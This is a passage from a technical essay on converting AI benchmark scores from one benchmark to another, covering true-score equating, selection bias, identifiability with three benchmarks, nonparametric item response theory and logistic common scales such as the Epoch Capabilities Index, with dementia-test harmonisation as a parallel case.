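With covariates, F and G become distributions within a group, such as AI models released in the same half-year, and each group gets its own conversion. A true score of 0.6 might then convert to 0.50 for an AI model from 2025 and 0.55 for one from 2026. Wilkins-Reeves and colleagues contrast their approach with an earlier one that let measurement error depend on covariates but required the same conversion for everybody.

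A buyer who wants a single table of equivalent scores can use these separate conversions to run the invariance check that Dorans and Holland proposed. Agreement between release periods is weaker evidence for a single table than disagreement is against it, because the same selection bias could shift the curve in every period.

### From one observed score to another

The theorem converts true scores, whereas the analyst has an observed score. Wilkins-Reeves and colleagues bridge the gap with an algorithm that draws random values many times:

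1. Draw a true score on the first benchmark from those that could have produced the observed score, weighted by how probable each one is.
2. Convert that true score with c.
3. Draw an observed score on the second benchmark from its measurement model, given the converted true score.

The probabilities in step 1 come from Bayes' rule. Each true score t gets a weight proportional to f(t)P(y | t), which is how common the true score is in the population multiplied by how likely it is to produce the observed score y. This makes the algorithm an empirical Bayes method, meaning that the analyst estimates the starting distribution from the data. With infinitely many draws, the share of draws equal to z is

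P(z | y) = ∫ P(z | c(t)) f(t)P(y | t) dt / ∫ f(t)P(y | t) dt.

The conversion has to come before any averaging. Suppose an AI model's true score is equally likely to be 0.7 or 0.9, and 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 convert to 0.30, 0.45 and 0.80. The average converted score is 0.55. Converting the average true score of 0.8 gives 0.45, which is 10 points too low as a prediction.

The individual draws are also useful, especially for questions about a whole population. Suppose true scores on a benchmark follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.10, and observed scores have a standard error of 0.089, as they would with about 30 items. Then 2.3% of AI models have true scores above 0.80. Replacing each observed score with the best prediction of its true score would put only 0.4% above 0.80, because the predictions vary less than the true scores do. Counting the random draws above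 0.80 instead gives the correct share. In a later version published in the *Annals of Applied Statistics*, Wilkins-Reeves, Chen and Chan add ways to quantify the uncertainty when members of one population have scores on different scales.

### Three answers for an observed score of 0.80

Take a long and a short benchmark with the same bell-shaped distribution of true scores, with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.10. The errors also follow bell curves, with standard deviations of 0.022 on the long benchmark and 0.089 on the short one. (For simplicity, the errors don't change with the true score.) The two true-score distributions are identical, so the correct conversion leaves every true score unchanged. An observed score of 0.80 can still convert to three different numbers:

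| Calculation | From 0.80 on the long benchmark | From 0.80 on the short benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Match the ranks of observed scores | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Treat 0.80 as a true score and convert it | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Predict the score on the other benchmark | 0.79 | 0.71 |

Matching observed scores gives 0.86 because error widens the standard deviation of observed scores to 0.102 on the long benchmark and 0.134 on the short one. The calculation is

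0.6 + (0.134/0.102) × (0.80 − 0.6) = 0.86.

This conversion is right for a buyer who wants the same share of AI models to pass on either benchmark. About 2.5% reach 0.80 on the long benchmark, and the same share reach 0.86 on the short one. If the threshold on the short benchmark were also 0.80, nearly 7% would pass. But the AI models that pass on each benchmark aren't equally able, even when the pass rates are equal. Those that reach 0.80 on the long benchmark have an average true score of 0.83, compared with 0.77 for those that reach 0.86 on the short one, because more of those that pass the short benchmark were lucky.

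The conversion to 0.80 gives the true score on the short benchmark that corresponds to a true score of 0.80 on the long one. A buyer who wants to restate a requirement for true performance should use this figure, and then decide separately how much evidence to demand that an AI model meets the requirement.

To predict one AI model's result, the analyst needs the third answer. An AI model drawn from this population that got 0.80 on the long benchmark has an expected true score of 0.79, because good luck is slightly more likely than bad luck among high scores:

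0.6 + [0.10² / (0.10² + 0.022²)] × (0.80 − 0.6) = 0.79.

The algorithm draws true scores around 0.79 with a standard deviation of 0.021, leaves them unchanged in the conversion step, and adds the short benchmark's error. The predictions have a standard deviation of 0.092, so a 95% range is 0.61 to 0.97. When the conversion starts from the short benchmark, the expected true score is only 0.71, because luck accounts for more of a high score there.

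Clinicians often use the first calculation. *Validation of conversion between mini–mental state examination and montreal cognitive assessment* converts scores between two dementia tests by smoothing the observed distributions and matching percentile ranks. It then checks the conversion in five cohorts by subtracting converted scores from real ones and reporting, among other figures, the mean and standard deviation of the differences. In the benchmark example, the mean difference would be a poor check because the prediction errors cancel exactly over the whole population. As a prediction, the converted score is about 7 points too high for AI models with 0.80 on the long benchmark and about 7 points too low for those with 0.40.

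### When different populations took the two benchmarks

So far both distributions have described the same AI models. In the uniform example, the correct conversion takes 0.6 to 0.5. If the AI models that took the second benchmark are all 0.1 better on it than the common population would be, their true scores run from 0.2 to 1.0. The median is then 0.6 on both benchmarks, so matching ranks converts 0.6 to 0.6. Every converted score is 0.1 too high.

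The analyst can't detect this error from the two separate distributions. As in Kolen's example of two successive years of students, a difference in ability can look the same as a difference in difficulty. The feasibility tests for the measurement models don't detect the error either, because they check measurement error within one benchmark.

A constant shift is also the simplest possible kind of selection. If evaluators ran only the stronger half of the population on the second benchmark, true scores there would run from 0.5 to 0.9. The following conversions would result:

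| True score on the first benchmark | Correct conversion | Conversion when only the stronger half took the second |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The error is 40 points at the bottom and zero at the top. This kind of selection could easily occur when few weak AI models are tested on a hard new benchmark. Conversions for the best AI models would be affected least, provided that the best models were tested on both benchmarks or that the best models on each benchmark were equally good.

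Selection can be strong in medical data as well. *A guide for researchers seeking training in retrospective data harmonization* (Shaaban, Tudorascu and colleagues, 2022) discusses a comparison of two US studies of older people, the first of a highly selected group and the second based in the community. The odds ratio between a genetic risk factor for Alzheimer's disease and a sign of the disease in the brain was 8.6 in the first study and 2.8 in the second. Participants also differed in education and other characteristics, so treating the two groups as one population would be hard to defend.

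Wilkins-Reeves and colleagues suggest checking how much a difference between the populations would matter by adding an offset a to the rank:

c_a(t) = G⁻¹(F(t) + a).

For the constant shift, an offset of −0.125 correctly converts 0.6 to 0.5. An analyst who doesn't know the direction of the bias could try offsets between −0.125 and 0.125, which give converted scores from 0.5 to 0.7. The offset fails near the ends of the scale. For example, at a true score of 0.42, the rank is 0.05, and subtracting 0.125 makes it negative. A single offset also can't correct for testing only the stronger half, because the correction needed shrinks from 1.0 at the bottom to zero at the top.

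The analyst still needs outside evidence, such as shared items, to decide which offsets are plausible. *Cognitive data harmonization in the ADRC Network and beyond* (Crane, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a project that put several versions of a dementia test battery on a common scale, using item-level results and anchor items that other studies had also used. Anchor items remove the need for equally able groups, but they must work the same way in every study.

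### The dementia-test study

The best direct evidence for matching true-score distributions also comes from the NACC Uniform Data Set neuropsychological battery. In 2015, the Montreal Cognitive Assessment (MoCA) replaced the Mini-Mental State Examination (MMSE) in that battery. According to Crane and colleagues, the battery changed because of intellectual property, and the replacement tests were meant to measure the same cognitive constructs. *Results From the NACC Uniform Data Set Neuropsychological Battery Crosswalk Study*, by Monsell, Dodge and colleagues, reports on a sample of people who took both the old and new tests in early 2014.

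Wilkins-Reeves and colleagues estimated the two true-score distributions from the first visits of 11,194 people with an MMSE score and 6,898 with a MoCA score. All were cognitively normal and aged 60 to 85. The researchers divided them into four groups by sex and by whether they had at least 16 years of education, roughly a college degree. Within each group, they estimated the distributions at each age from people of similar age. They then used MMSE scores to predict the MoCA scores of 420 people in the crosswalk sample, which they had not used to fit the distributions.

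They measured the quality of the predictions by the cross-entropy,

−Σ log P(zᵢ | yᵢ, xᵢ),

where yᵢ and zᵢ are a person's MMSE and MoCA scores and xᵢ contains the covariates. A prediction that gives the actual score a high probability adds little to the total, so lower is better. Three alternatives served as comparisons. One matched means and standard deviations and added random noise, which Wilkins-Reeves and colleagues call the current standard method. Another assumed that the log-odds of the latent trait, log(γ/(1 − γ)), follow a bell curve. The last was their own method without the uniform penalty.

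The version they had selected in advance, using repeat visits, reached a cross-entropy of 980.4 and did better than the alternatives. The best version in hindsight, which used a Gaussian measurement model instead of the Laplace one, reached 966.8. These totals correspond to typical probabilities of 9.7% and 10.0% for the score a person got. Giving all 31 possible scores equal probability would produce a total of about 1,442, or 3.2% per person. Choosing the measurement model without seeing any pairs of MMSE and MoCA scores therefore made the conversions only slightly worse. The strength of the penalty also made little difference until it reached about 0.1, after which the conversions got worse.

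The predictions were still fairly imprecise. A bell-shaped forecast with the right width would reach 980.4 if its standard deviation were about 2.5 points on the 30-point scale. Many cognitively normal people have similar scores, so that much uncertainty covers much of the range that matters.

The improvement over the standard method is also less impressive than it looks. The standard method matches means and standard deviations, which produces a single converted score. Wilkins-Reeves and colleagues turned that score into a forecast by adding noise with the full variance of MoCA scores. If scores follow bell curves, that is the right amount of noise only when the two tests correlate at 0.5, and at that correlation the forecast is no better than one that ignores the MMSE. At a correlation of 0.8, the noise is about 1.6 times too wide. The log-odds alternative was also at a disadvantage, because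 the researchers fitted it with an approximation that tends to underestimate variance. It did best when they paired it with a wider measurement model than the one they had selected.

A further comparison with a forecast from age, sex and education alone would have shown how much the conversion itself contributes. A good overall cross-entropy can come largely from knowing how MoCA scores are distributed among people of a given age.

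The study shows that separate samples can support usable predictions under favourable conditions, but a typical AI evaluator has smaller samples and less closely matched tests.

### When the two abilities are only correlated

Even the two dementia tests may not depend on exactly the same ability. Wilkins-Reeves and colleagues acknowledge that the traits may be highly correlated without one determining the other. In that case, matching ranks gives an optimal transport map, which turns one distribution into the other while moving scores by the smallest total distance. Suppose three AI models have true scores of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 on one benchmark, and the true scores on another are 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9. Matching them in order moves the scores by 0.1, 0 and 0.2, and no other pairing gives a smaller total.

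Wilkins-Reeves and colleagues suggest that this property may help explain why their conversions work well on real data. But the map depends only on the two distributions, so it would be the same if the true scores on the second benchmark were shuffled at random among the AI models. It converts a true score to the one at the same percentile on the second benchmark, which may be far from the model's actual true score there.

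In the earlier example, the true scores on both benchmarks have a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.10. If the correlation between them is 0.7, a true score of 0.80 on the first benchmark still converts to 0.80 on the second, but AI models with that true score on the first average only 0.74 on the second, with a standard deviation of 0.07. If the correlation were zero, they would average 0.60, and the conversion would still be 0.80.

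The algorithm's predictions are therefore too high for strong AI models and too low for weak ones, and their standard deviations are too small. For an AI model with an observed score of 0.80 on the long benchmark, the algorithm predicts 0.79 on the short one, with a standard deviation of 0.092. With a correlation of 0.7, the correct prediction is 0.73, with a standard deviation of 0.115.

Adding items to the second benchmark makes the overconfidence worse. If its error were also 0.022, the algorithm would give a standard deviation of 0.031, while the correct figure would be 0.076. The extra items measure the second benchmark's ability more precisely, but they don't increase the correlation between that ability and the one the first benchmark measures. The analyst can estimate this correlation only from AI models that took both benchmarks. There is separate evidence on whether AI benchmarks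 share one trait.

### Pulling a frontier AI model's score towards the average

The prediction step also pulls every score towards the population average, which may mislead for a frontier system. On the short benchmark, an observed score of 0.80 becomes an expected true score of 0.71. This adjustment is correct on average for AI models that the analyst knows nothing else about, and across the population it reduces the typical error in the estimated true score from 0.089 to 0.066.

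Pulling estimates toward the average reduces error for AI models near the average but increases it for those near the top. If an AI model with a true score of 0.80 took the short benchmark repeatedly with new items, its estimates would average 0.71. Its typical error would be 0.101, compared with 0.089 from using the observed score directly.

Before analysts see a frontier AI model's score, they usually know a good deal about it, such as its developer, release date and performance elsewhere. Suppose comparable frontier systems have true scores with a mean of 0.78 and a standard deviation of 0.04. With this group as the starting distribution, an observed score of 0.80 gives an estimated true score of 0.78. The earlier estimate of 0.71 came from treating the AI model as a random draw from a population that included many older and smaller systems.

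Using release date as a covariate can give a more suitable average, but the newest period contains the fewest AI models, and there may be none comparable to the new one. If the analyst estimated F before a much stronger AI model was released, F may give almost no weight to true scores as high as that model's. An analyst applying Bayes' rule would then attribute most of the model's exceptional result to luck. Measuring progress with such estimates would understate each new advance until enough similar AI models had arrived to change F.

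Leaving the score alone is also risky. Suppose an analyst compares 35 similar AI models and picks the one with the highest score on the short benchmark. That model was probably lucky as well as good, so it is appropriate to pull its score down. The case for lowering the score is much weaker if the analyst chose the model in advance because it was its developer's most capable system and had just been released.

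When no suitable comparison group exists, the analyst can convert a range of true scores without weighting them by how common they are. For an observed score of 0.80 on the long benchmark, the 95% confidence interval for the true score runs from 0.76 to 0.84, and converting both ends gives the corresponding interval on the second benchmark. This avoids the pull towards the average, but the conversion still depends on F and G, which near the top may be estimated from the scores of only two or three AI models.

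## What scores on several benchmarks identify

Matching two separate distributions gives the right conversion only if both benchmarks would put the AI models in the same order, and the distributions alone don't show whether they would. Wilkins-Reeves and colleagues decide this beforehand, through expert judgement or a study of people who took both tests. For their dementia data, they relied on the clinical task force that had guided the change of tests. AI evaluators can often check the order directly, because many AI models have scores on two or more benchmarks.

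### Testing the one-to-one relation with two scores

Let p and q be an AI model's true scores on benchmarks A and B, and suppose that the measurement errors on A and B are unrelated. The errors then average out of the product of the two observed scores, so the average product across AI models estimates the average of pq. More generally, if an AI model gets y of n items right on A and z of m items right on B, and both errors are binomial, the average of

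[C(y, j)/C(n, j)] × [C(z, k)/C(m, k)]

estimates the joint moment E[pʲqᵏ], for any j up to n and any k up to m. Joint moments describe how the true scores vary together, which two separate distributions leave open.

A one-to-one relation q = c(p) restricts the joint moments, because it makes E[(q − c(p))²] zero. Suppose a 500-item and a 30-item benchmark are equally difficult, so that c(p) = p, and true scores average 70% with a standard deviation of 10 points. If every AI model has the same true score on both, its observed scores differ only through measurement error, and the differences have a standard deviation of 8.4 points. If 40 AI models took both benchmarks and their differences had a standard deviation of 11 points, measurement error alone would produce a spread that large less than 1% of the time. The excess, √(11² − 8.4²) ≈ 7.1 points, estimates the typical gap between a model's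 true score on one benchmark and the score converted from the other. A gap of this size corresponds to a correlation of about 0.75 between the true scores.

For a curved conversion, the analyst can adapt the two-score feasibility test by putting the other benchmark in place of the repeat. The best-fitting distribution F has to reproduce the shares of all pairs of scores:

h(y, z) = ∫ P_A(y | t) P_B(z | c(t)) dF(t).

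A pass is again only weak evidence, since some wrong measurement models would pass even with unlimited data.

A failed test of the one-to-one relation is ambiguous too. In the example, the AI models may have different strengths on the two benchmarks. But if prompts and graders increased the short benchmark's error from 8.2 to 10.8 points, error alone would explain the differences. An analyst can use two scores to test the relation only if they already know how large the error is.

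### Three benchmarks when the measurement model is unknown

Imagine that evaluators record only whether each AI model passes a benchmark. On A and B, 45% pass both, 15% pass only A, 15% pass only B and 25% pass neither. At least two explanations fit exactly:

| | First explanation | Second explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of strong AI models | 50% | 80% |
| Chance that a strong AI model passes each benchmark | 90% | 75% |
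| Chance that a weak AI model passes each benchmark | 30% | 0% |
| Share that pass both A and B | 45% | 45% |
| Share that pass neither | 25% | 25% |
| Share that pass A, B and an equally hard third benchmark | 38% | 34% |

Testing more AI models on A and B would never separate the two explanations, but a third benchmark does. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, build on a theorem by Joseph Kruskal to say when three scores are enough. Their latent variable is a class, such as weak, middling or strong. Scores on three benchmarks determine the share of AI models in each class, and each class's score distribution on each benchmark, under these conditions:

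- The analyst knows the number of classes, r, and every class has some members.
- Within a class, the three scores are independent of one another.
- The Kruskal ranks of the three benchmarks add up to at least 2r + 2.

Each class's score distribution on a benchmark can be written as a row of probabilities. The benchmark's Kruskal rank is the largest number I such that any I of these rows are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. If all r rows are independent on every benchmark, the ranks add up to 3r, which is enough for two or more classes. With three classes, a benchmark's rank falls to 2 if middling AI models score exactly like an even mixture of weak and strong ones. If this happens on one benchmark, the ranks add up to 3 + 3 + 2 = 8, which is still enough. If it happens on two, the sum is 7 and the theorem no longer applies.

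The solution is unique except for the names of the classes, which the analyst can assign by looking at which class scores higher. With right-or-wrong items instead of whole benchmarks, Allman and colleagues show that 2⌈log₂ r⌉ + 1 items are enough for a unique solution with r classes, for almost all parameter values (⌈ ⌉ means rounding up). That is three items for two classes and seven for eight. Having more free shares in the data than unknowns does not guarantee a unique solution. A model with three classes and four right-or-wrong items has 15 free shares and 14 unknowns, yet infinitely many solutions fit.

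If ability varies continuously, there are no separate classes to count. Hu and Schennach (2008), in *Instrumental Variable Treatment of Nonclassical Measurement Error Models*, cover this case. They wrote for economists whose regressions contain a badly measured variable, but three benchmark scores can take the places of the outcome, the measured variable and the instrument. With W for the latent trait, the conditions become:

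- The scores and the trait have bounded densities, so the scores are continuous.
- Given W, the three scores are independent.
- On two of the benchmarks, scores depend on W in enough detail that different distributions of W could never produce the same distribution of scores. (The formal term is injectivity or completeness.)
- On the remaining benchmark, any two values of W give different score distributions. A pass-or-fail result can satisfy this.
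- On one benchmark, some measure of the centre of the error, such as its mean or median, is zero at every value of W.

*Controlling for Latent Confounding with Triple Proxies* (2022) restates the result without the condition on the error's centre. The data then identify everything except the labels on W, which the analyst can reorder freely. For benchmarks, the analyst can easily meet the centring condition by labelling each trait level with its expected score on A. The average error on A is then zero by construction, and the expected score on B at each level is the conversion function.

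Real benchmarks can only approximate these conditions. A benchmark with n items has n + 1 possible scores, which are too few to distinguish all distributions of a continuous trait. For the same reason, at most n + 1 classes can have linearly independent score distributions on it. The same AI models must also have scores on all three benchmarks. If the scores in Ho and colleagues' table were spread at random, three benchmarks would share only about one AI model. The Open LLM Leaderboard has thousands of AI models with answers on the same six benchmarks. Many of them, as Hardy and colleagues point out, are fine-tuned, merged or compressed versions of a few base models, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated models would.

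### Why conditional independence is the critical condition

Conditional independence separates ability from error by counting whatever the three scores have in common as the trait and anything peculiar to one benchmark as error. An AI model that is unusually good at coding keeps its advantage on a coding benchmark across new runs and new items, so the advantage is part of its true score there. The three-benchmark results still count that advantage as error unless it also appears on another of the benchmarks.

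The damage from a violation is easiest to see with straight-line relationships. Suppose that scores on A, B and C have equal spread and each correlates at 0.8 with the trait. Each pair of benchmarks then correlates at 0.8² = 0.64. The analyst, who sees only the pairs, recovers A's correlation with the trait as

√(r_AB × r_AC / r_BC).

Now suppose A and B use the same agent scaffold, which suits some AI models better than others, and this raises r_AB to 0.80. The formula gives 0.89 for A and B, and 0.72 for C. The conversion from A to C has a slope of 0.72/0.89 = 0.8 when it should be 1, so a score 10 points above average on A converts to only 8 points above average on C.

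The three correlations cannot reveal the mistake, because three estimates can match them exactly. A fourth benchmark, D, allows a check, because conditional independence implies that r_AB × r_CD equals r_AC × r_BD. If D also correlates at 0.64 with the others, the two products are 0.51 and 0.41, which violates this equality.

Dependence among the items of a single benchmark does less harm. Allman and colleagues extend their result to blocks of scores, requiring independence only between blocks, so errors on ten questions about one passage can be correlated if the passage appears in only one benchmark. This helps because the evidence on items is mixed. Hardy and colleagues found dependence on the Open LLM Leaderboard, but *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* found little using Q3, the correlation between two items after subtracting what the fitted ability predicts. Q3 averaged 0.004 on HellaSwag,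 a test of common-sense sentence completion, and 0.002 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. After an adjustment, it exceeded 0.20 for only 1% of item pairs on HellaSwag.

Even a correlation of 0.004 between all pairs of items would make the standard error of a 500-item score about 1.7 times what it would be if the items were independent. For conversion, though, the choice of benchmarks matters more. Three benchmarks with different authors, answer formats and graders are more likely to satisfy the condition than three coding tests run in the same scaffold. Splitting A into halves or rerunning it doesn't provide an independent third score, because both results depend on the same special strengths.

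### Response curves without a formula

Nonparametric item response theory applies similar reasoning to individual items. Its basic model, which Robert Mokken developed in 1971, assumes a single latent ability but no particular formula for the response curves. *Smoothness-constrained model for nonparametric item response theory* (2017) describes the model's two main restrictions: answers to different items are independent given the ability, and the chance of a right answer to each item never falls as ability rises.

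A single trait could explain almost anything if the curves were not required to rise. *Introducing Flexible Monotone Multiple Choice Item Response Theory Models and Bit Scales* (2024) illustrates this with one mathematics item and one reading item. Test takers are numbered by type, where 1 is weak at both, 2 is good only at reading, 3 is good only at mathematics, and 4 is good at both. The type number works as a single trait that accounts for both skills, but the reading curve goes up, down and up again, so requiring every curve to rise rules this trait out.

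If all curves rise with one trait, AI models that solve one item should on average do at least as well on any other item as models that fail it, which an analyst can check. In *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients*, Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue (2026) use this to search for faulty items. For each pair of items, they find the non-decreasing function of one that best predicts the other and record the share of variance it explains, with a minus sign if the two items are negatively related. An item with a low average over all its pairs is suspect. It may, for example, have a wrong answer key, which tends to mark strong AI models as failing. On three AI benchmarks where reviewers had already identified bad items, this score matched or beat the usual statistics at finding them. Removing such items before a conversion makes the assumption of rising curves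 more plausible.

*Zipbench* (2026) reports more favourable evidence from repeated tests of 20 language models on each of four well-known benchmarks. Each model mostly solved the items below some difficulty threshold and mostly failed those above it, and the models differed mainly in where that threshold lay. This supports Mokken's assumption only indirectly, because it shows that one model's success falls as items get harder, whereas the assumption concerns success on one item across models.

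Rising curves alone don't make the curves unique. *Item Response Theory* (2021), a review, warns that the data generally fail to identify a statistical model in which both the curves and the trait distribution are free. Jeffrey Douglas showed in 2001 that the problem fades as the number of items grows, provided the analyst fixes the trait distribution. His proof excluded some of the most common curves, including the normal ogive, an S-shape based on the bell curve. He (2023), in *Extended Asymptotic Identifiability of Nonparametric Item Response Models*, extended it to cover them. He's conditions are:

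- There is one trait, and answers are independent given the trait.
- The trait has a uniform distribution from 0 to 1, so it is simply a test taker's rank in the population.
- Every curve rises. Between any two ranks strictly inside 0 and 1, the slopes of all the curves stay between fixed positive limits, however many items there are.
- Each curve levels off at its own floor and ceiling, which need not be 0 and 1, and no curve approaches them much more slowly than the rest.

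Under these conditions, if two sets of curves, P and P*, imply the same distribution of answers, the largest difference between them, max |P(θ) − P*(θ)|, shrinks to zero as the number of items grows. Assuming a uniform distribution loses no generality, since one can turn any continuous trait into ranks. Allowing for floors matters for AI benchmarks because many use multiple-choice questions.

The proof uses each AI model's answers to the other items to estimate its rank. With 500 other items, a standard inequality puts the chance that the model's share of right answers differs from its expected value by more than 10 percentage points below 1 in 10,000. The share therefore nearly determines the model's rank, and the success rate on the remaining item among AI models with a given share nearly determines that item's curve. Any two candidate sets of curves must both match these success rates.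 With 30 other items, the same inequality gives no useful bound on the chance of a 10-point difference.

The theorem assumes that the analyst knows the exact distribution of answers, as if infinitely many AI models had taken the test, and it does not give the size of the error for a particular number of items. Many benchmarks also violate the condition on slopes, because they include items that every AI model solves or that none solves, and the curves for those items are flat.

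### Relabelling the trait changes its intervals but not the conversion

Using ranks as trait values is one of many possible labelings. The choice of labeling affects every statement about distances on the trait but not the conversion between benchmarks.

Let G be any continuous, strictly increasing function, and give each AI model with trait θ the new label λ = G(θ). Replace every curve P(θ) by P*(λ) = P(G⁻¹(λ)), and replace the trait density f by the density f* of the new labels. An AI model has the same chance of solving each item as before, because only the name of its trait level has changed. The probability of getting any set of items right is therefore also the same:

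∫ Π Pᵢ(θ) f(θ) dθ = ∫ Π Pᵢ*(λ) f*(λ) dλ,

where Π multiplies over the items in the set. No amount of data can favour one labelling over another. Since G can stretch one part of the scale and squeeze another, the data don't identify which of two gaps in ability is larger.

For the conversion, let R₁ and R₂ be the response curves of two benchmarks. After relabelling, a true score of t on the first benchmark corresponds to the label G(R₁⁻¹(t)). The second benchmark's new curve begins by undoing G, so

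R₂*(R₁*⁻¹(t)) = R₂(G⁻¹(G(R₁⁻¹(t)))) = R₂(R₁⁻¹(t)) = c(t).

G cancels, so the conversion is the same for every labelling. One can also think of the conversion as the set of all pairs (R₁(θ), R₂(θ)). Relabelling the trait levels doesn't change this set, even if it reorders them arbitrarily, as the Hu and Schennach result permits.

Two logistic curves one unit apart illustrate the proof:

R₁(θ) = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)),  R₂(θ) = 1/(1 + e^(−(θ − 1))).

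A true score of 60% on the easier benchmark means odds of 1.5, so θ = log 1.5 ≈ 0.41. On the harder benchmark the odds are 1.5/e ≈ 0.55, which gives a true score of about 36%. With the label λ = e^θ, the curves become λ/(1 + λ) and λ/(e + λ). A true score of 60% now corresponds to λ = 1.5, and the harder benchmark again gives 1.5/(e + 1.5) ≈ 36%. The rank column below assumes that θ follows a standard bell curve:

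| Label θ | Label e^θ | Label as rank | True score, easier benchmark | True score, harder benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 50% | 50% | 27% |
| 0.41 | 1.5 | 66% | 60% | 36% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 84% | 73% | 50% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 98% | 88% | 73% |

On the θ scale, the steps from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 are equal. On the exponential scale, the second step is nearly three times as large as the first, and in ranks it is less than half as large. The last two columns are the same under all three labellings.

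*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* applies this limit to charts of AI progress, which depend on the intervals between capability levels. Unless we assume one shape for all response curves, the data determine capability only up to an increasing transformation, which can change those intervals. Similarly, *Nonclassical Measurement Error in the Outcome Variable* (2020), an economics paper, shows that when the outcome contains error of an unknown form, the data identify a regression function only up to a strictly monotonic transformation.

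The relabelling cancels only if it is the same for every AI model. If one group took A and another took B, an analyst could relabel only the second group, and the conversion would change. In the logistic example, moving the second group's trait by one unit makes the benchmarks look equally hard, so 60% converts to 60%. Assuming logistic curves doesn't prevent this. *A Regularised Latent-Class Item Response Model for Detecting Measurement Non-Invariance* (Wallin and Huang, 2026) shows that shifting and stretching one group's trait leaves the likelihood unchanged if that group's item curves can adjust to compensate. Items that work identically in both groups prevent this separate relabelling, as *Differential Item Functioning* (2026) also explains. AI models with scores on both benchmarks prevent it too, because a new label for such a model applies to both of its scores.

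### Floors, ceilings and the range of shared AI models

A conversion exists only where the first benchmark distinguishes between levels of ability. If 3% of a benchmark's items have wrong answer keys, its response curve may level off at 97%. All AI models that have reached this ceiling have the same true score, even if their true scores on a harder benchmark range from 60% to 95%. The same happens at the floor of a four-option multiple-choice benchmark, where all models too weak to solve any item score about 25% by guessing, however much their abilities differ.

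Conversions become unreliable well before a curve is completely flat. Suppose two benchmarks have logistic curves three units apart. True scores of 97%, 98% and 99% on the easier benchmark convert to 62%, 71% and 83% on the harder one. With 500 items, an observed score of 98% on the easier benchmark is compatible with true scores from about 96.8% to 99.2%, which convert to 60% to 86% on the harder one. Conversion in the opposite direction is very stable, since scores from 62% to 83% on the harder benchmark all convert to between 97% and 99% on the easier one. It can therefore be reasonable to convert scores to a saturated benchmark even when converting from it is unreliable.

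The range of the shared AI models also limits which conversions the scores can identify. If the strongest of them has true scores of 70% on A and 45% on B, then for an AI model with 80% on A, rising curves imply only that its true score on B is between 45% and 100%. Assuming two logistic curves of equal steepness gives 58%, but this precision comes entirely from the assumed shape. Gaps inside the range have the same effect on a smaller scale. If no shared AI model has a true score between 50% and 70% on A, a score of 60% on A can convert to anything between the B scores that correspond to 50% and 70%.

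### Chains of benchmarks

When no AI model took both A and C, a benchmark B that shares AI models with each can connect them:

c_AC(t) = c_BC(c_AB(t)).

In the earlier example, 12 older AI models took A and B, and nine newer ones took B and C. Suppose the response curves are logistic and each benchmark is one unit harder than the one before. The older AI models have true scores on B from 20% to 60%, and the newer ones from 45% to 90%. Scores can be converted from A to C only where the two groups overlap, from 45% to 60% on B, which corresponds to 69% to 80% on A and 23% to 36% on C. The full conversion therefore covers only 11 points of A, although each link covers a fairly wide range. A true score of 60% on A converts to 36% on B, where there are no newer AI models, so the data show only that the score on C is below 23%.

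Errors also accumulate. A true score of 75% on A converts to 52% on B and then to 29% on C. An error in the first conversion passes through the second one and gets multiplied by its slope, which is 0.82 at this point. If each conversion has an independent standard error of 4 points, the standard error of the result is

√((0.82 × 4)² + 4²) ≈ 5.2 points.

A slope above 1 would enlarge the first error. If all slopes were 1, four links with standard errors of 4 points each would give a combined standard error of 8 points.

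Errors in the same direction add up faster than independent errors. If selective publication made every link 2 points too high, a chain of five links with slopes of 1 would be 10 points too high, whereas independent errors of 2 points would combine to about 4.5 points.

The links must also be conversion functions rather than regression forecasts. If neighbouring benchmarks have a correlation of 0.8, each forecast moves a fifth of the way back to the mean. After three links, an AI model that started two standard deviations above average would appear to be only about one above.

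In a chain of benchmark pairs, however long, no AI model has taken three benchmarks, so the data lack the three-way table that would identify an unknown measurement model. The analyst has to estimate the size of the errors from other data, such as split halves and reruns. Running a few of the AI models on both A and C would test the chain directly and could expose bias accumulated along it.

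## Fitting a common scale with an assumed response curve

A nonparametric conversion covers only the range of scores achieved by AI models tested on both benchmarks. The most common method for AI benchmarks extends beyond that range by assuming the shape of the response curve. Ho and colleagues use the same S-shaped curve for every benchmark, changing only its position and steepness, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is based on the same assumption.

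### The equation and the fit

The expected score of AI model m on benchmark b is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)),  where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

C_m is the AI model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is the benchmark's slope. An AI model whose capability equals the difficulty is expected to score 50%. The slope is high when a benchmark's tasks are all about equally hard, because scores rise quickly once AI models reach that difficulty. Ho and colleagues started from a simpler idea, that scores rise linearly with capability until the benchmark becomes too easy. They chose the logistic curve instead because they expected gradual transitions at both ends.

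Their table of 179 AI models and 38 benchmarks gives 179 + 2 × 38 = 255 unknowns. Least squares chooses the values that bring predicted scores closest to observed ones, with a small penalty on large values. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* writes out the quantity that the index's earlier version minimised, for M AI models and B benchmarks:

Σ (predicted − observed)² + [0.1/(M + 2B − 2)] × [Σ (α_b² + D_b²) + Σ C_m²].

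For a table the size of Ho and colleagues', the factor in front of the penalty is about 0.0004. GPT-5's capability of 2.65 then adds as much to the loss as a 5-point error on a single score. The penalty therefore mainly affects AI models and benchmarks with few informative scores, pulling their estimates towards zero.

Without the penalty, the scale's unit would be as arbitrary as its zero, because doubling every slope while halving every capability and difficulty changes no predicted score. Ho and colleagues fix both the zero and the unit by giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, the original GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-4.5 at 2.09. The index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

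### A conversion between two fitted curves

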